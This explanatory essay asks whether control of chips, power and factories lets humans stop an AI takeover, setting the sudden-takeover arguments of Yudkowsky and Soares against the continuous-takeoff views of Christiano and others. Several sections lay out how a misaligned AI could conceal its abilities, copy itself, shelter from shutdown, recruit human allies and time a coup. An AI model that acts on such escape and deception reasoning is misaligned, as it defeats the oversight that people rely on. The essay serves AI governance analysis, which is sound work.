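# Does dependence on chips, power and factories give humans leverage over advanced AI? The sudden-takeover and continuous-takeoff views

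## The dispute and the terms it uses

Advanced AI systems run on specialized chips in large data centers. The companies that develop these systems rely largely on other firms to design, manufacture and power this equipment. If an AI system, or a group of people using one, tried to seize control of a country or the world while depending on machines that others build and power, could those others stop it?

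*Physical leverage* is the power that outsiders have over an AI project because they can withhold chips, energy, parts or labor that it needs. Some threat modelers (researchers who work out step by step how an AI catastrophe could unfold) think it would barely slow a dangerous project, while others think it is one of the main things that would. Hardly anyone disputes that today's AI depends on outside suppliers. The argument is mostly about whether suppliers could notice a danger and act on it before the project no longer needed their cooperation.

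### What an AI project needs from other people

Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips and supplies over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. All of these companies except Huawei send their designs to TSMC, whose factories are mainly in Taiwan. US export controls pushed Huawei onto a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that TSMC packages with each processor.

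The bottleneck in this chain changes over time. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Processor wafers were easier to get, because the four big US designers used only about 11% of the leading-edge supply and could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more. A project that lost one source of wafers could have tried to outbid those makers too, but it could not have replaced lost memory this way, because AI chips were already using nearly all of the supply.

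The historian Chris Miller told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip alone (Regan, 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). Miller judges whether a dependence matters by "supply elasticity". Relying on others is less of a worry when a good has several sources or when producers can quickly make more of it. Advanced chips have few sources, and producers cannot quickly make more of them.

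Electricity has more suppliers, but new capacity is slow to build. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centers had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Prospect reported in 2025 that buyers of a new gas turbine faced a five-to-seven-year wait.

Chip factories also depend on what their workers know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points to the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Lee thinks that if every semiconductor employee vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on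 this knowledge.

Some developers also depend on other companies for access to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cloud company could therefore cut off OpenAI's access to chips that are already running. Only a government or a power utility could do the same to Google.

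### Installed compute and the flow of new chips

*Installed compute* is the stock of chips already running in data centers. A *supply cutoff* is an end to deliveries of new chips, parts or energy. It stops installed compute from growing, but the existing machines keep running unless someone also cuts the power.

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power had been sold by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 used as a common unit). Buyers need time to install chips, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were in operation. If every factory had stopped shipping on the last day of 2025, the stock in operation could still have grown by a quarter to two thirds as customers installed the rest.

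A cutoff stops a developer's computing power from growing. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a developer growing at that rate suddenly received nothing new, after one month it would have about 90% of the compute it would otherwise have had, after six months half, and after a year a quarter. The loss would build more slowly for the world as a whole, whose total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

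The aging of existing chips adds little to the pressure from a cutoff of new ones. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. That figure reflects when better chips overtook them, not when they stopped working. A developer cut off alone would fall behind its rivals, but if the cutoff hit everyone, the old chips would remain the best available.

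Developers can also keep improving their models with the chips they have. *Software-only growth* means accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it is possible, and how far it could go, are among the most contested questions in the dispute. If it could go far, a supply cutoff would not stop the progress that matters.

Switching machines off does not have this weakness, but it requires someone with authority over the place where the machines are located. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Two governments therefore have most of the world's installed compute on their territory.

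### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

Physical leverage could be used against a company or state using AI to take power over everyone else, or against a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) taking power for itself. Bales (2024) distinguishes these cases in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* before turning to the second. The distinction matters here because suppliers have a different relationship with each target.

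Leverage over a company resembles ordinary law enforcement, since a court can summon its managers and its suppliers can break their contracts. Leverage over a state with its own data centers and soldiers is more like sanctions, and smugglers get some goods past sanctions. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had.

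A misaligned AI has no accounts or premises of its own at first. It runs on its developer's chips, and the developer pays the bills, so suppliers may keep serving the AI unknowingly. It is more exposed than a company in one respect, because its developer can also turn it off. Bales expects people to respond to an AI's use of force by trying to shut it down, with help from any weaker AI systems they still control, and thinks this risk might lead an AI to prefer trade.

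Bales also notes that the danger of AI ruling over people may be confined to a middle band of ability. AI systems below that band are too weak to gain power over humans, while those above it have little use for human labor and little to fear from human anger. Physical leverage also has an upper limit, because it lasts only while the AI needs people. It would end with what Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor.

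### Takeoff, decisive advantage and the two views

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers measure it in several ways. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* mainly uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson calls this kind of measure capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the time AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one.

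A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough that no one else could stop its holder from taking control. The full term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as superiority sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder may not have used the advantage yet, so outsiders can lose their leverage before anything visible happens.

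On the *sudden-takeover view*, whose best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI could go from manageable to unstoppable before outsiders can respond. On the *continuous-takeoff view*, which owes most to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI reaches each dangerous level of ability only after slightly weaker AI is visible and already in wide use.

Cotra sketches a fast and a slow takeoff that roughly match these views in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Both sketches start from AI that, in 2028, can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. In the fast one, AI that has taken over AI research improves itself to vastly superhuman ability within months. Physical technology hardly changes while this goes on. Then it leaps ahead by centuries' worth of progress in months, weeks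 or even days. In the slow one, AI improves AI here too, but the loop does not get going until machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI. People see changes in the physical world beforehand, and the whole transformation takes years. Chipmakers and power companies have a much stronger hold in the slow case, because growth has to pass through their factories. (Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss extreme risks from AI expect neither, and think there will be no takeoff at all.)

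A "slow" or "continuous" takeoff can still be fast. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that newcomers take the term to mean they will have extra years. The post argues that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner, because useful AI would be speeding up AI development along the way. A commenter there gives an example in which superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations to train and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Progress between the two is continuous, but a developer whose computing power grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, would cross the gap in about ten months.

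The sudden-takeover view requires only that progress be too fast for outsiders to react to, not that the AI's abilities jump. In Cotra's fast case, the AI's cognitive powers grow rapidly but smoothly throughout, while physical technology seems to advance abruptly to people outside the AI companies.

Economic impact is also distinct from ability, because output can stay flat while ability soars. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson gives the extreme case, in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system takes over. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress can also show up late and suddenly in the figures for the whole economy. If the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 1% of output and triples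 every year while the rest stands still, total growth is 2% in the first year, 6% in the second, 17% in the third and 43% in the fourth, so anyone who waited for signs of danger in the growth statistics would lose a couple of years.

### What has to hold for leverage to work

Four conditions must all be met before physical leverage can stop a dangerous project:

- the project needs something that outsiders control;
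- the outsiders learn of the danger in time;
- they agree to act;
- the loss bites before the project's advantage is secure.

Everything after the need itself is a matter of timing, and a line of algebra makes the timing plain. Count from the moment the project becomes dangerous. Let *w* be the time until outsiders learn of it, *a* the further time they take to agree and act, *b* the time from their action until the loss stops the project, and *T* the time until the project has a decisive advantage. Leverage works only if

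*w* + *a* + *b* < *T*.

If a project is three years from a decisive advantage, and outsiders need six months to notice, a year to agree and another year for a chip cutoff to hurt it, they succeed with six months to spare. If *T* is one year instead, they fail even if cutting the power would stop the machines at once, because they will still be negotiating when the advantage becomes secure. Another commenter on the LessWrong post focuses on the period when governments could do something unprecedented, which runs from when senior officials realize what is coming until AI systems exist that could take over if they worked together. That period is roughly *T* − *w*, and both *a* and *b* have to fit inside it.

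Takeoff speed affects all of the last three conditions because it sets *T*, and therefore how much delay outsiders can tolerate at any point. The other disputed assumptions are narrower. Software-only growth affects whether the project needs new chips and how long a cutoff takes to have an effect, but the project still needs electricity. *Hidden capability*, ability that an AI system or its developer has without outsiders knowing, lengthens *w*. How fast institutions respond is *a*, which depends partly on suppliers' interests, since the firms best placed to withhold chips are the ones that earn the most by selling them.

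These assumptions tend to hold or fail together. If AI progress came mainly from software, inside a few companies' data centers, takeoff would probably be shorter, a chip cutoff would take longer to have an effect, and outsiders would have fewer new factories and power plants to notice. If progress had to wait for construction, all three would change in the outsiders' favor. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore give a misleading estimate of whether leverage works, because a mistake about the source of AI progress would bias several of them in the same direction.

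## Arguments that control over supplies comes too late

The fullest case for the sudden-takeover view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), together with a long online supplement in which they answer readers' objections. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. They think that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill everybody, and that control over its supplies will not prevent this. They never set out the argument about supplies in one place, but it comes down to four premises:

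1. A superintelligent AI can use human infrastructure until it has built its own.
2. Copying gives it a large workforce at once.
3. Thinking can replace many slow experiments, so building its own infrastructure does not take long.
4. It does not reveal itself while people could still stop it.

If all four are true, nobody has a reason to withhold supplies until withholding them no longer works. In the timing condition *w* + *a* + *b* < *T*, having human machines and plenty of copies raises *b*, because the AI can last a long time without deliveries. Fast research lowers *T*, and concealment raises *w*. Concealment matters most, because people who notice a dangerous AI on machines they control can cut the power, however good its research is.

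### Borrowed machines and instant copies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that an AI does not need to design a supply chain from scratch. They say it can run on existing computers, take control of existing industrial machines, and use existing robots and laboratories to make better ones, and so "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it is self-sufficient.

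On this premise, advanced AI does depend on physical supplies, but that dependence gives no one leverage over it, because suppliers refuse an order only if they see a reason to. A chipmaker or laboratory that thinks it is dealing with an ordinary customer will keep delivering.

*Contra EY*, an essay from June 2022, disputes how easily an AI could put those machines to new uses. It responds to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, in which an AI breaks free of human infrastructure in a few steps, helped by people who do not know whom they are working for. Quoting a forum comment, the essay objects that no factory on Earth runs entirely by itself. Even a highly automated plant makes one set of products and needs physical changes to make anything else. People bring in its materials, carry half-finished work between its lines and test what comes out. A new chip takes 14 to 24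 weeks to go through a plant already built to make it. *Contra EY* estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before robots could replace people in its supply chain.

The 30-year figure is based on how long past inventions took: 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft, 36 from the first synthesis of an mRNA vaccine to mass production, and 40 from Einstein's relativity paper to the atomic bomb. I would not rely much on these numbers.

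Inventors spent much of that time waiting for money or demand, and the starting dates are early, since physicists had known about nuclear fission for less than seven years when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. The essay also lists quick projects, such as Moderna's first batch of COVID vaccine, which came 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, though Moderna could build on decades of earlier work. How long an AI would take depends heavily on how much of the groundwork people have already done.

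The point about factories is stronger. It does not refute the premise, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI would rely on human industry at first, but it implies that the AI would have to avoid notice for longer. It is weaker against an AI that does not care about its own survival, since such an AI would not be deterred by the prospect of its machines breaking down once everyone was dead. *Contra EY* replies that this AI would still have to develop its weapons through human laboratories, unless people could already do the same harm without it.

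Copying also avoids the delay that raising and training a workforce could cause. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that around 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They conclude that once an AI exists that could take over with a million copies of itself, a million copies would soon be running. They put little weight on comparing the number of instances to a human population, because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person.

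Cutting off chip supplies does not stop an AI workforce that runs on installed compute. Every copy needs a machine that somebody owns, so turning off the machines would stop it, but the right ones have to be found in time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can do this, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Companies can turn off individual servers, and they are experimenting with layers of defenses to detect suspicious behavior, stop AI agents and shut down the resources those agents use. Researchers do not yet know whether this would work on a system that was trying to evade it. Copying therefore protects an AI well against a chip supplier, but it protects against the machines' owners only if the AI can spread beyond their machines or keep them from noticing.

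### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds a thousand times faster than human ones would not produce technology a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour grocery trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes. The hour in the store remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

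1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). An infinitely fast car would make the grocery trip three times faster.

The hour in the store stands for waiting on experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could shorten that too. They list six ways:

- work out the answer from observations that already exist;
- find a test that is as reliable but faster;
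- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel;
- combine several tests in one and untangle the complicated results afterwards;
- build equipment that does the experiments faster;
- take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true.

If tricks like these cut the hour in the store to ten minutes, the trip would take 22 minutes, about eight times faster than on horseback.

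The same arithmetic shows that the outcome depends on what share of the work is unavoidable waiting. Suppose *Contra EY* is right that the work would take 30 years at a human pace, and that thinking time shrinks to almost nothing. The AI would then need three years if a tenth of the 30 years is unavoidable waiting, but less than four months if a hundredth is. Outsiders who take a year and a half to notice and respond would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. Nobody has measured that share for technologies that do not exist yet.

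The supplement's examples show that the share can shrink, but not by how much. The Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods, but it still took 13 of its planned 15 years. Einstein's general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers could see that the theory was right before astronomers tested it on new data at the 1919 eclipse. Reasoning replaced an experiment in this case, but it could do so because astronomers had already spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit. Confirming a theory is also much less work than building a machine from it.

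Space probes are an odder example, because Yudkowsky and Soares use them to make two nearly opposite points. They point out that engineers who can't risk experimenting on a probe put great effort into getting it right beforehand. But Kraus (2025), in a review of their book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the book compares controlling a superintelligence to building a probe because the defects often show up only after launch. The two uses are consistent if a superintelligence makes far fewer mistakes than human engineers do, but the probes are not evidence that it would.

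Critics most doubt that an AI could develop nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, by thinking alone. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a sign of what intelligence can do in biology. *Contra EY* objects that the system gave one stable shape per protein and could not handle molecules that bind to the protein. AlphaFold 3 has since removed part of that limitation. A deeper problem is that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no such archive exists for a kind of molecular machine that nobody has built. An AI might have to make and measure the parts before it could finish the design.

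One answer is that ordinary data contain far more information than people extract from them, and that an AI needs only one workable design out of a vast number. It could also choose parts whose behavior is easy to predict, or send out a plan that already includes the experiments, so that it would not have to wait for each result before ordering the next test. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that the problem seems to require mostly thinking and that testing need not take very long. They call this a guess and say their argument does not depend on it, since a superintelligence would win without any such technology. This supports their conclusion about who wins more than it supports the claim about speed, because an AI with more ordinary technology would have to use human factories for longer.

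The need for secrecy would also slow an AI's research. Running many tests in parallel takes equipment, deliveries and people, all of which leave traces. An AI that kept its activity small enough to go unnoticed would lose some of the speed described in the list of six ways. The natural reply is that it would need to hide only its purpose. AI companies want their systems to do research, so an AI could do much of what it needed as part of work its developer had approved.

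### Staying hidden while people could still act

The supplement's *Chapter 6* page rejects the idea that people could just pull the plug: "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue." The argument is that an AI that understands its situation knows people can turn it off, so it behaves well until they no longer can. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" and that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists.

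How long an AI has to stay hidden depends on how fast it can work. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 5% chance of discovering it in any given month. It then has an 86% chance of going unnoticed for three months, but only a 16% chance of going unnoticed for three years. If experiments are slow, the AI is much less likely to stay hidden long enough, even if it is very good at hiding.

In The Spectator's review of the book, Kraus objects that an AI that has to trick, bribe or frighten people into helping it still needs them. They could shut it down, and anyone it approaches might report it. Kraus adds that developers could use cheap, fast language models to check a more powerful system's memory, messages and output for signs of malice. In the book's takeover story, the developer does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this unrealistic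 now and even less plausible by the time such an AI exists.

A different objection is that some AI would reveal itself as a threat before it was strong enough to win. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that developers often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned model may expect to have its goals changed or be replaced before it is capable of a takeover. It might then make a clumsy attempt early. Christiano also expects weaker systems to reveal the danger first.

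Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI could cause a disaster, but they doubt that people would draw the right conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies should hurry to build a better one for defense. In *The Lemoine Effect* they add that AI systems have already, in small and unimpressive ways, deceived people and tried to escape or remove limits on themselves, and that companies and governments got used to ignoring this behavior. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* looks at possible disasters, including AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none of them would lead to an adequate response.

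This reply replaces the original premise, that people would have nothing to notice (a claim about *w*), with the premise that they would notice and fail to act (a claim about *a*). Better monitoring helps people notice but does little to make them act. The new premise also partly supports the continuous-takeoff view, because people could have stopped a weak AI that they chose to ignore.

### A takeover by numbers alone

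Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems about as capable as people, not just superintelligent ones, could defeat humanity through numbers and resources if they worked together.

The numbers come from comparing the computation needed to train an AI with the computation needed to run it. Karnofsky took figures from Ajeya Cotra's work on AI forecasting and supposed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The ratio is 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is only as reliable as that ratio. If training took 10²⁷ operations and running a copy took the same amount of computation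 as before, there would be about 300,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company.

Karnofsky grants that people could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs. But he thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe from shutdown, either on property that human allies held for them or on a company's own servers, while appearing to work normally. From there they could earn money, buy more computers and build up enough military strength to deter an attack, as many fairly small countries have done. The AIs would not have to be self-sufficient by then, because outsiders who could still cut off their supplies would be afraid to do it.

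This version relies much less on new technology than Yudkowsky and Soares's does, but the AIs need more of everything else. They have to acquire land, chips and power on a scale that suppliers might notice, and they cannot count on a scientific leap to shorten the process. Karnofsky expects some warning signs. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

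The AIs also have to cooperate. Kraus argues that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, as well as billions of people, with reasons to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might instead make a deal with each other. Karnofsky leaves open whether AI systems would share goals, but thinks it reasonably likely if developers make them all in similar ways.

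Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily help. Karnofsky argues that if human-level AI used only a tiny part of the world's computers, a single escaped system could copy itself onto the rest. If he is right, the chips not running human-level AI are a danger no matter who owns them.

### Controlling chips before superintelligence exists

Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, yet they want far stricter control of hardware than exists anywhere today. They separate two uses of that control, though not under these names. *Preventive leverage* means using control over chips, factories and energy to stop people from building a dangerous AI. *Reactive leverage* means using it against an AI or project that is already dangerous. The four premises count only against reactive leverage, since an AI that does not exist cannot hide or copy itself. Preventive leverage works on companies and governments,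 which need thousands of chips and have known locations.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the supplement, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to report runs above 10²² in advance to a new international agency. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors. With 16 chips, a secret project would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned one. The book itself gives eight chips as a clearly safe limit.

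The notes on *Article V* explain why the chips have to be in known places beforehand. Inspectors can then check what the chips are doing or confirm that they are off, and governments can destroy them if a country persists in breaking the treaty. Data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and data centers with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that began looking only after an emergency had started would have to find the chips and inspect or destroy them while the AI was already running.

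New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The notes on *Article VI* treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a country that buys chips and then leaves the treaty can use them for only a few years, while one that first builds its own chip industry can keep making them for many years. Countries outside the treaty would get neither chips nor equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends treating AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials.

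In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a more detailed case for acting early. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so a plan to stop just short of that point may overshoot. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, simply running it can do harm, so governments would have to police every use of AI chips instead of only large training runs. If the system can also do AI research, it may find algorithms that make up for restricted hardware, which would be another route to software-only growth. The researchers also reject the idea that governments could track only new chips because these will soon outnumber the old ones. They think the number of unmonitored chips matters, regardless of their share of the total.

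Even preventive leverage weakens if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without reporting anything. Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms, more efficient chips and ways to train AI on scattered or consumer hardware. The agency could also lower the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are not sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

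The proposal still relies partly on reactive leverage. It lets existing chips keep running, so a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could intervene. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of current AI, and they trust inspection and enforcement to cover the added risk. The nuclear record is a reason for caution, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposed treaty's drafters note this and think even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

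It is consistent to hold that humans have leverage before superintelligence but not afterwards, but this view assumes there is little in between. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI too strong to stop. If there is a long period when AI is plainly dangerous but still needs what other people control, suppliers and governments would have time to use reactive leverage.

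## Arguments that physical dependence slows a takeover

Some writers expect a long period of that kind, for three reasons that people often confuse. The first is *continuity*. Christiano argues that weaker AI will come first and change the world, so the first AI able to overpower people would face people who already had strong AI of their own. The second is *dependence*. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed the people who run its power plants and chip factories would destroy itself. The third is *diffusion*. The economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology brings power as it slowly spreads through an economy, so no single project gains much power by being clever.

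Any one of these could hold without the others. AI could improve smoothly in a world where robots already ran the factories, and an AI that became superhuman overnight would still need electricity. They also help outsiders in different ways. Continuity mainly shortens *w*, the time before anyone notices a danger, and gives responders better tools. Dependence lengthens *T* because an AI would first have to replace many workers, and diffusion lengthens it because many organizations would first have to adopt the AI.

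### Weaker AI comes first

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" took up arguments that Hanson had made a decade earlier. Christiano argues that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would itself have an enormous effect. So the world should already be in upheaval by the time anyone has the better version.

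Christiano's growth test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, and he expects that it will. Output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If he is right, people would see about two decades' worth of ordinary growth in four years before growth became explosive. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

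In Christiano's opinion, the best argument on the other side comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans build power stations and chimpanzees don't, so a modest change in design seems to have made a huge difference. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for skill at technology, while AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. (Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 exchange that evolution came across the change anyway, so engineers might too.)

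In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects that by the time some AI could beat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that training weeds out systems that hold back. Developers should therefore see an AI do something only slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machines.

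This would help suppliers and governments notice a danger, and they could use their own AI to look for it. But widespread AI makes people slower to switch it off. A government could shut down a laboratory's experimental system with little disruption, but it would hesitate if the system handled payments, hospital records and air defense. A continuous takeoff therefore shortens *w* but may lengthen *a*, the time people take to agree and act.

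### Losing control before growth shows it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, objects that people could lose control before the growth figures show anything unusual. AI's abilities lead both to faster growth and to what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, but each follows after its own delay. Companies have to turn an ability into products, get them past regulators and persuade customers to change how they work before it raises world output, whereas an AI only has to neutralize whoever could stop it to take control. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together.

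Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent for a takeover that comes before growth accelerates. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on one analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth takes off. Christiano discussed the objection with him and still expects growth to come first, partly because AI products should get from the laboratory to the market much faster than earlier inventions did.

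Kokotajlo's objection is another reason not to use growth statistics as an alarm. It is a weaker objection to the continuous-takeoff view itself, because suppliers have other evidence. A chipmaker sees its customers' orders, and a utility sees how much power a data center draws. The conquests are also a poor precedent for a sudden takeover, since they took about two centuries and the losing side could see the ships, although that did not save it.

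### Smooth progress and sudden action

Christiano does not claim that continuity keeps people in charge. The first half of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists agreements, several of which weaken the case for physical leverage. Christiano agrees that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist, and that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future if extremely powerful misaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere. Christiano also thinks less than a year would pass between AI that only does research and AI that controls robots everywhere.

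If an AI becomes dangerous while it is still only doing research, and has a decisive advantage once it controls robots everywhere, *T* is under a year. Cutting off new chips would take months to have a serious effect. Cutting the power would work at once, but outsiders would have only a few months to decide to do it. Christiano does not count on them deciding in time. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the response to COVID made him less confident that it would.

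Smooth progress can also produce sudden behavior. An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover might rise from zero by two percentage points a month, while the AI waits to try until the chance reaches 90%. People would see no attempt for 44 months, and in the 45th they would face one that would probably succeed. Weaker systems would have come first, as Christiano said they would, but none would have alerted people by attempting a takeover.

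He would reply that people need not wait for a takeover attempt. They can study beforehand whether AI systems change their behavior to fool their developers, and they can use the weaker systems to speed up research on preventing misalignment. A continuous takeoff gives developers the opportunity to do both, and both would help a good deal, but only if developers choose to do them and do them well.

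### Killing the people who run the machines

Yudkowsky once wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would not survive either. People run the grid that supplies its electricity, and they make and replace the parts that break. Its processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on the chip supply chain and its workers' know-how.

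If an AI killed everyone, power plants would run out of fuel or break down long before most chips wore out. If each chip lasts exactly six years and the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year until deliveries stopped, about 85% of the chips would be less than two years old at that point and would still work four years later. The AI would therefore need to take over the grid almost immediately, but it would have years to work out how to make chips.

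AI Impacts considers several ways around the problem. The AI could learn to do all the work itself, but it could not trust its skills without practicing them. People would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need all of them, and they live all over the world. The argument fails if the AI does not care whether it survives, although an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power.

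A reader commented below the essay that it never looks at these problems from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The criticism is fair, because an AI that needs people can leave them at work. Engineers at TSMC, like the suppliers in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, will carry on as long as they see no reason to stop. The AI researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), drew a parallel with the overthrow of the Aztec empire. Most of the fighters who overthrew it were local people with grievances against it who had allied with a small Spanish force, and the Spaniards later subjugated them too.

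An AI can also wait until it no longer needs anyone, which would not require rebuilding today's supply chain. Shulman describes the minimum as a set of machines that can make parts faster than they wear out. If the machines last five years on average, the AI has to replace about a fifth of them each year, including chips, without human help. The replacement chips could be much worse than those TSMC makes now. Shulman grants that such a set would have to be very large with current technology, so the AI would first need better manufacturing methods.

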